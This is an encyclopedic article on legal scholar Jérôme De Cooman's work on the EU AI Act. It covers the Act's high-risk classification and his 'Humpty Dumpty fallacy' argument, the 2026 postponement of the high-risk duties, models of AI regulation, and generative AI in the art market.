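# Jérôme De Cooman on the EU AI Act's high-risk scope and AI competition law

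## Jérôme De Cooman's career and the EU rules he writes about

Jérôme De Cooman is a legal scholar at the University of Liège in Belgium. He writes on how the European Union regulates artificial intelligence and on AI in competition law, the rules against cartels and abuses of market power. Most of his work on regulation concerns the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on AI systems. The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, many of which it identifies through Annex III, a list of areas of use such as recruitment and policing. De Cooman's best-known argument is that a system's absence from this list does not show that the system is low-risk. He calls this mistaken inference the Humpty Dumpty fallacy. He made the argument against the European Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 (the Proposal). The EU's legislators rewrote parts of the text before adopting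 it in 2024, and they amended it in July 2026.

De Cooman earned a master's degree in law at Liège in 2017 and one in management in 2018. That year he joined the Liege Competition and Innovation Institute (LCII), a research centre at the university, as a junior researcher. He also taught European law and a course on big data and AI, to engineers as well as lawyers. According to the LCII's *DE COOMAN Jérôme*, his doctoral project was to compare regulation that starts from risk with regulation that starts from rights, in biotechnology and environmental law. By the time he defended the thesis on 31 May 2024, its subject was the AI Act. His supervisors were Pieter Van Cleynenbreugel, a professor of EU law at Liège, and Nicolas Petit of the European University Institute, with whom he had already written on models of AI regulation. In *The AI Act as a regulatory framework for technology*, De Cooman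 (2024) argued that EU legislators tend to mix several justifications for a law without spelling them out, and that the AI Act has the same defect.

De Cooman's work on competition law won him a prize before his doctorate did. In March 2023 he won the Rubén Perea Award for competition lawyers and economists under 30, according to *Announcing the Winner and Finalists of Chillin’Competition’s 3rd Rubén Perea Award* (2023), a post on Chillin'Competition, the blog that runs the award. In the winning paper, he argued that AI does not make cartel screening, the practice of searching market data for signs that firms are colluding, a complete solution.

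Several profile pages, including the LCII's, still list him as a doctoral student. A more recent list of the people who run a Jean Monnet centre at Liège, JUST-AI JMCE's *JUST-AI-JMCE Governance Board*, gives his post in 2025 as "Research Professor (Premier Assistant)" in the law department. In 2026–27 he teaches the University of Liège's *Advanced European Artificial Intelligence Law*, a 20-hour course that covers the AI Act, algorithmic collusion, price discrimination, cartel screening and copyright in training data. At a conference in Dublin in June 2026, he presented *Harmonised, yet Fragmented* (De Cooman, 2026), which examines the meaning of "criminal offence" in the AI Act and its consequences for automated enforcement of competition law.

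### From ethics guidelines to binding law

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems began as ethical advice. In 2018 the Commission appointed an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked it for guidelines. The group published a draft for public consultation on 18 December 2018 and the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. It received more than 500 comments in between, according to the European Commission's *Lignes directrices en matière d’éthique pour une IA digne de confiance*.

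The draft guidelines promised a mechanism through which organisations could choose to sign up. De Cooman recounts that respondents to the consultation criticised purely voluntary adherence. Their criticism is understandable, because a company whose product would fail the requirements loses little by declining to sign. The final guidelines were still voluntary.

De Cooman (2020), in *Ethique et intelligence artificielle*, retraced how the guidelines came about. He reviewed how an ethical approach can go wrong but concluded that it was still worth having, because ethics and law are symbiotic. His view that the two are symbiotic has held up rather well, since the Commission turned much of the guidelines' content into a draft law just over two years after the final version.

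The European Commission's White Paper on AI (*Livre blanc sur l'intelligence artificielle*) of 19 February 2020 was the intermediate step. The Commission observed that existing law already reflected some of the experts' requirements, but that in many sectors no rule specifically covered transparency, traceability or human oversight. It suggested mandatory requirements for high-risk applications on training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight. Fourteen months later, these requirements became Articles 10 to 15 of the Proposal, with some regrouping.

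The experts had set seven requirements. The table shows where each one went.

| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Counterpart in Articles 10 to 15 of the Proposal |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: people must be able to oversee the system, disregard its output and stop it |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10: quality and management of training, validation and test data |
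| Transparency | Article 13: instructions and information for the organisation that uses the system |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10, in part: examination of the data for possible biases |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None |
| Accountability | Articles 11 and 12, in part: technical documentation and automatic logs |

The Commission wrote in its explanatory memorandum to the Proposal that it had derived the requirements from the experts' guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. Some of the duties are much more concrete than the ethical guidelines behind them. Under Article 14, for example, a high-risk system must allow the people who supervise it to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it.

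But the table makes the Proposal look a little closer to the experts' requirements than it was, because the Proposal narrowed several of them. Environmental well-being appeared only in Article 69, as a possible subject for voluntary codes of conduct. Privacy was left to data protection law. The experts had wanted people to know when they were dealing with an AI system and to be able to get an explanation of its decisions, but Article 13 required transparency towards the "user", which in the Proposal meant the organisation operating the system. In recruitment, that is the employer, not the job applicant. The experts had also included redress for people harmed by a system under accountability, but the Proposal gave those people no right to complain to an authority. The 2024 Act fixed part of this. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a supervisory authority, and Article 86 gives people a right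 to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system.

The biggest change was in scope. The experts had addressed their seven requirements to every AI system. The Commission made most of them compulsory, but only for high-risk systems, and went back to encouraging voluntary codes for the rest. As far as these requirements go, a system outside the high-risk class in 2021 was therefore in about the same position as every system in 2019, though other law, such as data protection and anti-discrimination law, covered it in both years. Making the requirements binding on fewer systems was sensible if the list of high-risk systems tracks risk well, but the old complaint about voluntary adherence still applies to any dangerous systems the list misses.

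Three years of negotiation followed. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position in December 2022 and the European Parliament in June 2023, and the two reached a deal in December 2023. In *La construction du Règlement UE sur l’intelligence artificielle*, a talk in Paris, De Cooman (2024) presented the result as the product of negotiations and power relations. The AI Act is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its additions included a chapter on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for which the Proposal had no specific rules.

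### The levels of risk

The AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. A large employer, for example, may not in most cases use software that reads its employees' emotions from their faces. This is one of nine prohibited practices, alongside social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. Software that ranks job applicants' CVs is a high-risk system, which the AI Act allows if both the company that supplies it and the employer that uses it meet a set of duties, including the later versions of Articles 10 to 15. A chatbot on the employer's website is subject to a lighter transparency duty, under which visitors must be able to tell that they are talking to a machine. The AI Act imposes almost no specific duties for a spam filter, though the filter's maker may adopt a voluntary code of conduct.

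The Commission usually draws these four levels as a pyramid. In the Proposal they corresponded to Articles 5, 6, 52 and 69, and in the AI Act the last two have become Articles 50 and 95. The pyramid is a simplification, because a single system can be subject to both transparency and high-risk duties, and the rules on general-purpose models fall outside the four levels.

The European Commission's public guide to the law, *AI Act*, labels the bottom layer "minimal or no risk", which implies that the systems in it have been found harmless or nearly so. In *Without Any Prejudice*, a set of slides on the Proposal, De Cooman (2022) instead called it "non-high-risk", a term that describes only the systems' legal status and leaves open how dangerous they are. His argument about the list depends on this distinction between legal status and danger.

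### What applies in December 2026

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Under the 2024 text, the duties for Annex III systems would have started on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I would have started a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone both as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The text appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have started. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force.

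| Rules | Start date in the 2024 Act | Start date now |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, with four extra months for one duty |
| Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | Not in the Act | 2 December 2026 |
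| High-risk duties, Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Companies whose generative systems were already on the market got the extra months. They had until 2 December 2026 to start marking synthetic text, images, audio and video as such, and that deadline has also passed.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III. Section 1 contains the rule that makes a system high-risk, so for now no system is legally high-risk. Section 2 contains the requirements for these systems, including those on data, documentation and oversight, and Section 3 contains the obligations of the companies that supply and use them. Other provisions on high-risk systems, such as the right to an explanation, formally apply from the Act's general start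 date of 2 August 2026, but it is hard to see what they could apply to before Section 1 takes effect. Article 6(5), the only paragraph in the three sections that is not delayed, binds only the Commission, which must publish guidelines on classification. An employer can therefore use CV-ranking software in December 2026 without meeting any of the high-risk requirements, although data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply.

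The legislators gave two main reasons: the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that should supervise them. Neither reason implies that the systems turned out to be safer than the legislators had thought. The Commission had wanted the date to depend on its own finding that the standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and Council kept only those two fixed dates.

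Parliament and Council also wrote that the amendments would not reduce the level of protection. That is difficult to reconcile with the delay, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The omnibus clarifies that one unit sold in time is enough to cover later units of the same type and model, so a company that first sells a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 can go on selling it unchanged indefinitely. Each month of delay adds to the number of exempt systems. Only systems meant for public authorities face a deadline to comply, 2 August 2030.

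Raposo (2026) criticizes the omnibus from the opposite direction in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She thinks the AI Act regulates too much and asks too much of high-risk systems, and she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, they mostly give Brussels more time. She has a point about Annex III at least, because the omnibus leaves its list as the legislators wrote it in 2024. The omnibus does amend Annex I (to move machinery under its own sector's rules) and Annex VIII, and it adds an Annex XIV.

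The new ban matters more to De Cooman's argument than the new dates. The 2024 AI Act neither prohibited apps that "undress" people in photographs nor listed them in Annex III, so they faced transparency requirements at most. In 2026 the legislators described such systems as a severe risk to health, safety and fundamental rights and moved them directly into the prohibited category. They cited the technology's spread since the Act's adoption, which is fair, but the apps were doing harm well before the ban, when the Act did not class them as high-risk.

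## Models of AI regulation and the reasons for regulating

Six months before the Proposal, Petit and De Cooman (2020), in *Models of Law and Regulation for AI*, tried to work out when the law should wait for harm, as it did with the "undressing" apps, and when it should act first. They sort legal thinking about AI into four models, find a serious flaw in each, and offer a fifth. In July 2021 they published a handbook chapter with the same title and the same models (Petit and De Cooman, 2021).

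### Four models and their flaws

Lawyers who use the "black letter" model take existing law as given and ask how it applies to AI. Patent law, for example, protects an invention only if it would not be obvious to a person skilled in the field. If AI systems can improve themselves, it becomes unclear whose skill should set the standard. Petit and De Cooman think this model tends towards irrelevance, because lawyers need facts to reason about and, when they lack real cases, take them from science fiction. Most science fiction written before 2000 put people of the 2020s in flying cars, and a legislature that had prepared for that future would have written detailed laws that are useless today. This criticism is weaker now that lawyers have real disputes over AI to work with.

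Under the "emergent" model, AI is new enough to need its own branch of law, such as a law of drones or a law of robots. In 1996, the American judge Frank Easterbrook mocked the urge to write special rules for each new technology as the "law of the horse". Petit and De Cooman argue that special rules for AI are redundant, since AI imitates human conduct and a law for AI will mostly copy the law for humans. For example, ordinary liability rules can deal with a robot gardener that causes damage while mowing a lawn.

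Rules written for people work for mowing, but less well where AI does something no person could do. Nobody can collect and compare billions of faces by hand, so rules written with human observers in mind may not cover the untargeted scraping of facial images, which the AI Act prohibits.

The ethical model puts moral principles first, as the Commission's experts did in their 2019 guidelines. Petit and De Cooman list three problems with it:

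- **Ethics lobbying:** organisations use ethical debate to delay or replace binding law.
- **Ethical relativism:** people disagree about what is right. The Moral Machine experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gathered 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare, from 233 countries and territories. The answers fell into three broad cultural clusters.
- **Ethics shopping:** companies do their research where standards are weak, and can then export the results.

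I would not rely much on relativism, because disagreement between respondents does not prove that every answer is equally good. Such disagreement is also not a weakness specific to ethics, since a parliament has to settle the same disagreements when it writes a binding law.

Risk regulation, the model behind the AI Act, tries to lower the probability or severity of harm before it occurs. Regulators weigh costs against benefits where they can measure the risk, and rely on precaution where they cannot. Petit and De Cooman fear "knee-jerk" rules, meaning unwarranted precaution after an accident and a public outcry. They write that after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, some countries with little exposure to earthquakes gave up nuclear power and turned to fossil fuels. They likewise expect a ban on AI autopilots if one crashes an airliner, even if flights with more human control are less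 safe.

The problem with this definition is that it relies mostly on the word "unwarranted". Whether regulation is warranted depends on whether the accident is good evidence about the risk being regulated, and public anger does not show whether it is. The 2026 ban on undressing apps also followed harm and outcry, but the banned apps themselves had caused the harm. The Fukushima accident was much weaker evidence about reactors in a country without earthquakes.

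### Regulation by type of externality

Petit and De Cooman see drawbacks in both regulating AI and not regulating it. Regulation can discourage innovation and be out of date by the time it takes effect. Interest groups can also capture it. Insurers, for instance, have a reason to lobby for compulsory driver insurance even for driverless cars. But if everything is left to the courts, investors avoid products whose liability they cannot predict.

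Their fifth model therefore matches the legal response to the externality, the harm or benefit that an AI system brings to third parties. The idea came from Petit's *Law and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Robots* (2017), which proposed distinguishing discrete, systemic and existential externalities. The joint paper calls existential externalities "existernalities".

| Type | Properties | Example of harm | Response |
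|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | Personal, random, rare or endurable | A robot gardener mistakes the neighbour's cat for a pest and sprays it with pesticide | Courts apply existing law afterwards |
| Systemic | Local, predictable, frequent or unsustainable | Machines displace factory workers | Legislators consider new rules and test them first |
| Existential | Global, improbable, unpredictable and terminal | Autonomous weapons lead to permanent war | Legislators intervene in advance, with expert input |

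An externality needs only one of the four properties to be discrete or systemic, while an existernality must have all four. "Local" here means the effect reaches a sizeable part of the population.

A poisoned cat does not threaten society, and courts that decide such cases separately can try out different solutions. Mass job losses are too large a problem to handle case by case, but regulators can still try a rule in a limited area and measure its costs and benefits. Petit and De Cooman point to Japan's "Tokku" zones, where robot makers could run tests on public roads. With an existernality, there may be no second attempt. Petit and De Cooman would like international organisations to act on these threats, but they expect gridlock and suggest that regional bodies such as the EU might go first.

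The AI Act instead sorts AI systems by use. It covers software that hires or manages workers but has no rules for software that replaces them, which is the paper's main example of a systemic harm. Its duties for high-risk systems will also start across the whole EU at the same time, without first being tested in a smaller area.

The model depends on sorting externalities into categories, and that sorting is unreliable. Petit and De Cooman admit that calling an externality good or bad is partly subjective, since automation may lower prices and also raise unemployment. They also describe a case that fits no category, in which a defective self-driving car seriously injures a bystander. The accident is personal, random and rare, but they hesitate to call it discrete because it raises wider worries about the technology. They cannot call it systemic either, since it is neither frequent nor local.

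By their own definition, though, the accident is discrete, because any one of the properties is enough. They list an industrial robot that kills a worker as a discrete case, even though such a death could raise the same worries. So they seem to be using an unstated test, something like public alarm, alongside the stated ones. The category matters because it determines whether a victim's lawsuit is the only response or a legislature also steps in.

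Autonomous weapons also don't fit the concept of an existernality well. An existernality has to be improbable, meaning that sensible people dismiss it as fiction, but the paper itself mentions endless discussions of these weapons at the United Nations. A permanent war, though terrible, would also not necessarily be terminal.

### False alarms and missed catastrophes

Petit and De Cooman defend early intervention against existernalities with an argument about two kinds of error. It runs as follows:

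1. A false negative (type II error) is a failure to act against a serious existential risk. A false positive (type I error) is action against an existential risk that was never serious.
2. The cost of a false negative is always existential.
3. The cost of a false positive is not necessarily existential.
4. A false negative is also irreversible, because nobody is left to correct it.
5. Therefore any false positive is more acceptable than any false negative, and objections to the cost of prohibitions carry no weight.

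The second premise is too strong. A serious risk may never materialise, so failing to act on it does not always end in extinction. To compare the options, one needs the probability as well as the loss. Let *p* be the probability that a technology destroys humanity if nobody bans it, *L* the loss in that case and *C* the cost of a ban. If the ban would remove the whole risk, it is worth having when

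$$pL > C$$

If the possible loss *L* is very large, even a small probability *p* can justify an expensive ban. But the ban's cost *C* is irrelevant only if *L* is infinite, and then any *p* above zero is enough to justify the ban. A legislature would then have to ban the robot gardener if there were any chance, however small, that it would end the world.

The third premise does not support the conclusion either. If false positives are "not necessarily existential", some may still be existential. Petit and De Cooman's model includes positive existernalities, such as cosmic exploration and radical human enhancement, and a mistaken ban could deprive humanity of one of them. It could also block a technology that would have protected people from another catastrophe. The response to Fukushima is a smaller example of the same problem, because the countries that gave up nuclear power did not eliminate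 risk by doing so.

Petit and De Cooman also seem to contradict themselves. Earlier in the paper, they borrow Nassim Taleb's idea of "black swans", which are rare, extreme events that people can explain only afterwards. They call preparing for these events "a waste of time and resources" and recommend "learning to learn" instead. Later they classify existernalities as black swans and recommend acting on them in advance. One could reconcile the two passages by reading the later one as a call for general preparedness, with experts ready to respond to surprises. But that reading doesn't fit a ban on autonomous weapons, which targets one specific danger that somebody has already foreseen.

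I think a weaker claim is still defensible. Because extinction is irreversible, legislators have reason to act against it on less evidence than they would need for a harm they could later repair. They would still have to estimate the probability of extinction and weigh the ban's downsides, which the original argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The AI Act's mixed reasons

The 2020 paper is about which response fits which harm. In his 2024 thesis, De Cooman turned to legislators' reasons for responding at all. He distinguishes economic, social, rights-based and risk regulation. The EU based the AI Act mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets it harmonise national laws so that the internal market works. He complains that legislators have mixed reasons for laws of this kind but leave them unstated, and adds that these reasons do not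 always fit together. He also concludes that uncertainty about a new technology did not make legislators more careful with the AI Act.

The university provides the full thesis only on request, and the public abstract does not describe his remedies in detail. It mentions suggestions "to make regulatory rationales more implicit". "Implicit" is almost certainly a slip for "explicit", since the next sentence describes proposals to make the AI Act's justifications "more explicit".

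De Cooman (2023), in the talk *La réglementation de l'intelligence artificielle en Europe*, distinguishes risk as the *object* of a law from risk as its *justification*. Almost any law can have risk as its object. Competition law, for example, could be described as regulating the risk of cartels. The fact that a law deals with risks therefore does not explain why it exists. In an October 2024 talk in Paris, De Cooman argued that risks are the AI Act's object but cannot be its justification without a proper risk analysis. He called the result a "pot-pourri réglementaire", a regulatory medley with the structure of a market law, the content of a risk law and values that shift between the market and fundamental rights.

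The AI Act's statement of purpose shows lawmakers wavering over which aim to put first. The Proposal began with the internal market. A 2023 negotiating text that De Cooman quotes began with human-centric, trustworthy AI and the protection of health, safety and rights, and put the internal market last. The adopted Act puts the internal market first again.

Mixing purposes may not be a defect. Article 114 requires the Commission to aim for a high level of health, safety, environmental and consumer protection when it proposes market rules, so the treaty provides for some mixing. A law negotiated by three institutions will also rarely have a single purpose. De Cooman's criticism is stronger where the purposes call for different tools.

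The AI Act borrows its method from product safety regulation, in which legislators set general requirements, private standards bodies work out the details, and companies mostly check their own compliance. De Cooman (2024), in *The Standardization of Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that this will be the most effective way to protect fundamental rights. He recalls the breast implants that a German body certified although they contained industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade material EU law required. An inspector could have tested the silicone, but no comparable test can determine how much discrimination is acceptable in a hiring tool.

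De Cooman (2025), in *Yet another revolution grounded on traditions*, calls it "arguably naïve" to assume that technical standards alone will prevent violations of rights. The law gives the people affected few rights they can enforce themselves, apart from the right to complain and a limited right to an explanation. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, also describe the law as a hybrid of product safety and fundamental rights, and warn that the combination can fail if it ignores the differences between the two traditions. Their agreement supports De Cooman's diagnosis, but it is not entirely independent because Petit co-supervised De Cooman's thesis.

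### Generative AI and the art market

De Cooman's work on art is an example of an explicit economic rationale. He first made the argument in *When Art Becomes a Lemon* (2023) and developed it in *EU rules of origin, signalling and the potential erosion of the art market* (2025). The argument rests on the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers do not, so buyers offer a price based on average quality, and owners of good cars stop selling.

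In De Cooman's version, the hidden quality is a work's origin. The seller knows whether a person or a generative system made a picture, but a buyer cannot tell by looking. Suppose buyers would pay €1,000 for a human-made picture and €200 for a machine-made one, and half the pictures on sale are human-made. Buyers then offer the average, €600, and painters who need €700 leave the market. If that reduces the human share to a quarter, the offer drops to €400, and more painters leave. De Cooman expects human artists to get less than their work is worth to buyers, but he does not expect the art market to collapse completely.

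The mechanism depends on buyers valuing human work more than AI work, and the evidence for this is weak. De Cooman cites an experiment by Ragot, Martin and Cojean (2020) that found a bias against art attributed to AI. He also looks at auctions. In 2018 Christie's sold the AI-generated *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy* for more than 43 times its high estimate, but later AI works sold close to their estimates and one did not sell. He acknowledges that five auctions cannot establish a trend.

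His remedy is a rule of origin, an idea from customs law. When several countries contribute to a product, EU law assigns it to the one where it last underwent substantial processing. By analogy, a picture would count as human-made only if the human contribution was substantial compared with the machine's. Choosing the best of twenty generated images would probably not be enough. Buyers who care about origin could then pay for human-made pictures, and others could ignore the label.

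Article 50(2) of the AI Act partly does this by requiring providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format, unless the system only assists with standard editing or does not "substantially alter" the user's input. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the maximum fine for breaching this duty is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Act does not define "substantially alter", the threshold on which De Cooman's rule depends. And because the marking duty falls on the provider, a gallery may sell a printed copy without any mark.

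De Cooman suggests that artists can help themselves by filming their work in progress. Such footage was a better signal before AI could generate convincing video. He also concedes that it would prove nothing for a novelist at a keyboard.

He now plans to test the premise that people value human-made art more. EU Legal Studies' *GALAPAGOS*, the page of a research project he leads at Liège, announces public consultations on this question and on what counts as a substantial transformation. If people do not care about origin, the lemons argument fails. The marking duty would still have a justification, because the legislators also cite misinformation, fraud and consumer deception in Recital 133. But those reasons support labels on much more content than art for sale, and they are less useful for deciding how much human work should make a label unnecessary.

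## What counts as high-risk under the AI Act

Under the Proposal, an AI system could become high-risk in two ways, one of which was through product law. Article 6(1) covered a system that was a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU laws listed in an annex, if those laws required an outside body to assess the product before sale. Software that controls a lift's brakes would usually meet both conditions. A talking toy might not, because toy law often lets manufacturers assess their own products.

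The other way for a system to count as high-risk was through Annex III, which had eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice. Only the particular uses named within each area were high-risk. In education, for example, the list included software that grades exams but not software that plans a school's timetable.

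The 2024 Act kept both routes and the eight areas, with some new uses inside them.

### The Humpty Dumpty fallacy

In *Humpty Dumpty and High-Risk AI Systems*, De Cooman (2022) argued that the Commission chose which systems to call high-risk and then treated the others as if they were not. He said this came "dangerously close" to the mistake of Humpty Dumpty in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who insists that a word means whatever he chooses it to mean.

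De Cooman starts from the idea that risk is a spectrum. The Proposal divided that spectrum into classes but never defined risk, so it gave no measure for deciding where one class should end and the next begin. Annex III was also exhaustive, so a system outside product law was high-risk only if the annex named its use, however dangerous the system was. The Commission treated everything else as non-high-risk, apart from the prohibited practices and a few systems with transparency duties.

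That last step is a fallacy. Even if every listed system is high-risk, some high-risk systems may not be on the list.

De Cooman's final premise is that the voluntary codes for systems not listed as high-risk probably seldom change what developers do. If they often did, a gap in the list would be fairly harmless, because developers of unlisted systems would adopt the high-risk requirements anyway.

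The logic is sound, but it doesn't prove much by itself. The Commission could reply that "high-risk" is a legal label, which a legislator may define as it likes. But that wouldn't justify the lighter duties on systems without the label. The Commission justified those on the ground that it should intervene only where the risk called for it, so the argument depends on whether the list does in fact leave out dangerous systems.

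The history of the high-risk list suggests that its contents depended partly on political judgment. In October 2020, six months before the Commission's Proposal, the European Parliament drew up its own exhaustive list, which included election campaigns, medical treatment and tax. The Proposal's Annex III had none of these, although product law covered some medical software. The 2024 Act then added systems meant to influence how people vote, systems that price life and health insurance, and emotion recognition in general. Legislators added insurers' pricing software because they had changed their minds about it, not because it had become more dangerous since 2021.

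### Recommender systems

De Cooman's main example is the recommender system, software that selects or ranks what consumers see. His second is software used by competition authorities. He argues that the problems recommender systems raise might well count as high-risk in a different context, and that the AI Act could have helped with them if it had applied.

Under the final Annex III, the same technique can be high-risk in one context and not in another. A system that targets job advertisements at particular people is high-risk, but one that targets advertisements for loans or diet pills in the same way is not, even though it could also exploit what it has learned about a person's weaknesses. The Proposal banned some manipulative systems, but only if they were likely to cause physical or psychological harm, which left out consumers who only lost money. The 2024 text refers to "significant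 harm" instead, so the ban can now cover serious financial harm, though it still applies only to extreme cases.

The Commission left recommender systems to another law, the Digital Services Act (DSA). Its 2020 draft of the DSA imposed recommender duties only on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. This threshold measures reach, which is a poor guide to how badly a system can hurt each user. A platform with 44 million users would have had no recommender duties.

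The final DSA, adopted five months after De Cooman's article appeared, addresses part of this objection. Article 27 requires all online platforms, except those run by small firms, to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have to change them. Platforms above the threshold must also offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling, and assess and reduce the systemic risks their recommender systems create.

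The DSA leaves two gaps. Platforms below the threshold have to explain their systems but not test them for harm. The DSA's definition of an online platform also covers only services that publish content supplied by their users, so a betting site that recommends wagers to its own customers is outside the recommender rules, whatever its size. Data protection, consumer and gambling law still apply to the site, but none imposes the AI Act's full set of requirements on data, logs and human oversight.

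In June 2023, Parliament proposed adding to Annex III the systems that very large social media platforms use to recommend user-generated content. The final Act left this amendment out. It would have added duties for platforms that the DSA already regulated most strictly, and would not have covered the betting site or most online shops.

De Cooman does not conclude that every recommender system should be high-risk. He warns against over-regulation in the same article, which fits his earlier criticism, with Petit, of "knee-jerk" rules. This makes his position more reasonable but less complete, because if only some unlisted systems should be added, he still needs a way to decide which ones.

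### What the Commission's consultations supported

One way to decide what counts as high-risk is to look at evidence of harm. In *Of Hypothesis and Facts* (2022), Ljupcho Grozdanovski, a legal scholar at Liège, and De Cooman examined whether the Commission had done so. They borrowed their method from the law of evidence. They treated the Commission's public consultations as fact-finding, like the collection of evidence before a trial, and asked whether the Proposal followed from what the Commission had found.

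The larger consultation ran from February to June 2020, after the White Paper, and had 60 questions and 1,216 respondents. A second one, on an early impact assessment, drew 131 responses. The respondents to the first came from 49 countries, but Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2023), in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!*, a much longer article, point out that five countries supplied 58% of them. These were the results on the questions that mattered most for the high-risk class:

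| Question in the 2020 consultation | Answers |
|---|---|
| Does AI need new rules? | New rules needed 37.75%; existing law may have gaps 29.19%; existing law is enough 2.63% |
| Should new compulsory requirements apply only to high-risk systems? | Yes 37.66%; no 27.22%; other opinion 18.17% |
| Do you agree with the White Paper's definition of high-risk? | Yes 21.63%; no 4.52%; no answer 63.08% |

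The White Paper defined an AI application as high-risk if significant risks were likely both in its sector and in its particular use. Grozdanovski and De Cooman object that the Commission built on this definition although only a minority of respondents had endorsed it. They also report that respondents preferred separate rules for each sector to a single law for all sectors, and conclude that the Commission had chosen its approach before consulting them. They accept that the focus on high-risk systems had support, since by their count about 45% of respondents to the second consultation wanted mandatory requirements limited to those systems.

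The figures are weaker evidence against the Commission than the two articles suggest. Most people skipped the question about the definition. Among those who answered yes or no, 83% said yes. The preference for sectoral rules comes from free-text answers, for which the articles give no count. More than 450 position papers that respondents attached were also unavailable to Grozdanovski and De Cooman. Annex III is organised partly by sector, so the Commission did not completely ignore that preference.

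A more basic problem with the method is that a consultation shows what people think about a risk, and people can be wrong. Grozdanovski and De Cooman acknowledge in the 2023 article that perceptions may be exaggerated. Better evidence would include audits comparing how often a hiring tool rejects qualified men and qualified women. The Commission said its sources included an external study of harms to safety and fundamental rights, but the two scholars could not obtain it. They can therefore show that the Commission failed to explain publicly how it got from its evidence to its list, but not that it lacked good evidence.

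Respondents' answers about specific uses better support De Cooman's argument about the list. Asked which uses worried them most, they named several that ended up in Annex III, such as recruitment, critical infrastructure and predictive policing. They also named the manipulation of human behaviour and political disinformation, which are among the main worries about recommender systems, but Annex III covered neither in 2021.

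In their 2023 article, Grozdanovski and De Cooman also consider whether the EU Court of Justice could strike down the Act as disproportionate. In *Monsanto* (2011), a case on genetically modified maize, the Court held that protective measures need a risk assessment that is as complete as possible. The Act would have trouble meeting that standard because rights violations are much harder to measure than, say, a chemical's toxicity. But the Court gives legislators wide discretion and usually intervenes only when a measure is manifestly inappropriate. Grozdanovski and De Cooman think the Act's consistency with existing EU law and fundamental values may be enough for the Court to uphold it.

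### Lists, exemptions and tests

The AI Act's list of high-risk systems provides less legal certainty than one would expect. Certainty is the usual argument for a list, because a company can look up its product and find out whether the duties apply without predicting how a court would assess its risks. *The Brussels Sphinx's Riddle* (Bertolini, Fedorczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares Article 6 to the riddle of the Sphinx, because a company has to work through two annexes, a set of exemptions, an exception to the exemptions and the assessment rules of other product laws. A company that wrongly decides its system is not high-risk can face penalties, while one that treats its system as high-risk as a precaution takes on heavy duties that its competitors may avoid.

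The exemptions are in Article 6(3), which was not in the Proposal. A system used for an Annex III purpose is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents;
- improves the result of finished human work, such as the wording of a draft;
- detects departures from earlier decision patterns, such as a teacher's unusual grades, without replacing human judgement;
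- prepares for an assessment, for example by translating documents.

A system that profiles people never qualifies. Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, and must document their reasons.

The exemptions allow for the possibility that a listed use is harmless, which is half of De Cooman's point. But they only take systems out of the high-risk class, and no matching clause brings in an unlisted system that poses a significant risk. The 2024 Act also defines risk, in Article 3(2), as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This only partly fills the gap De Cooman had complained about, because the Act doesn't specify how much risk counts as high.

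Defenders of the list can also point out that the Commission may amend it without a new law. Under Article 7, it can add a use if the risk is at least as great as that of uses already in Annex III. The new use must also belong to one of the eight existing areas, a limit that Cabral, in *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems under the AI Act*, considers the power's main flaw. The Commission could perhaps add a system that recommends political content, under democratic processes, but not the betting site, which falls outside all eight areas.

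Adding anything outside the eight areas requires ordinary legislation, which Cabral expects to be slow and to risk reopening the whole Act. The 2026 omnibus is a partial counterexample. It took only about eight months from proposal to publication, but its ban on "undressing" apps still came after the apps had caused harm.

Cabral would replace the closed list with a test of each system's effect on fundamental rights. Providers would run the test themselves, and the result would determine whether the system was high-risk. Systems now in Annex III would be presumed high-risk unless they met the conditions of Article 6(3). He argues that the test would also help businesses, since a company with a long development cycle could run it early instead of worrying that legislators might add its product to the list just before launch.

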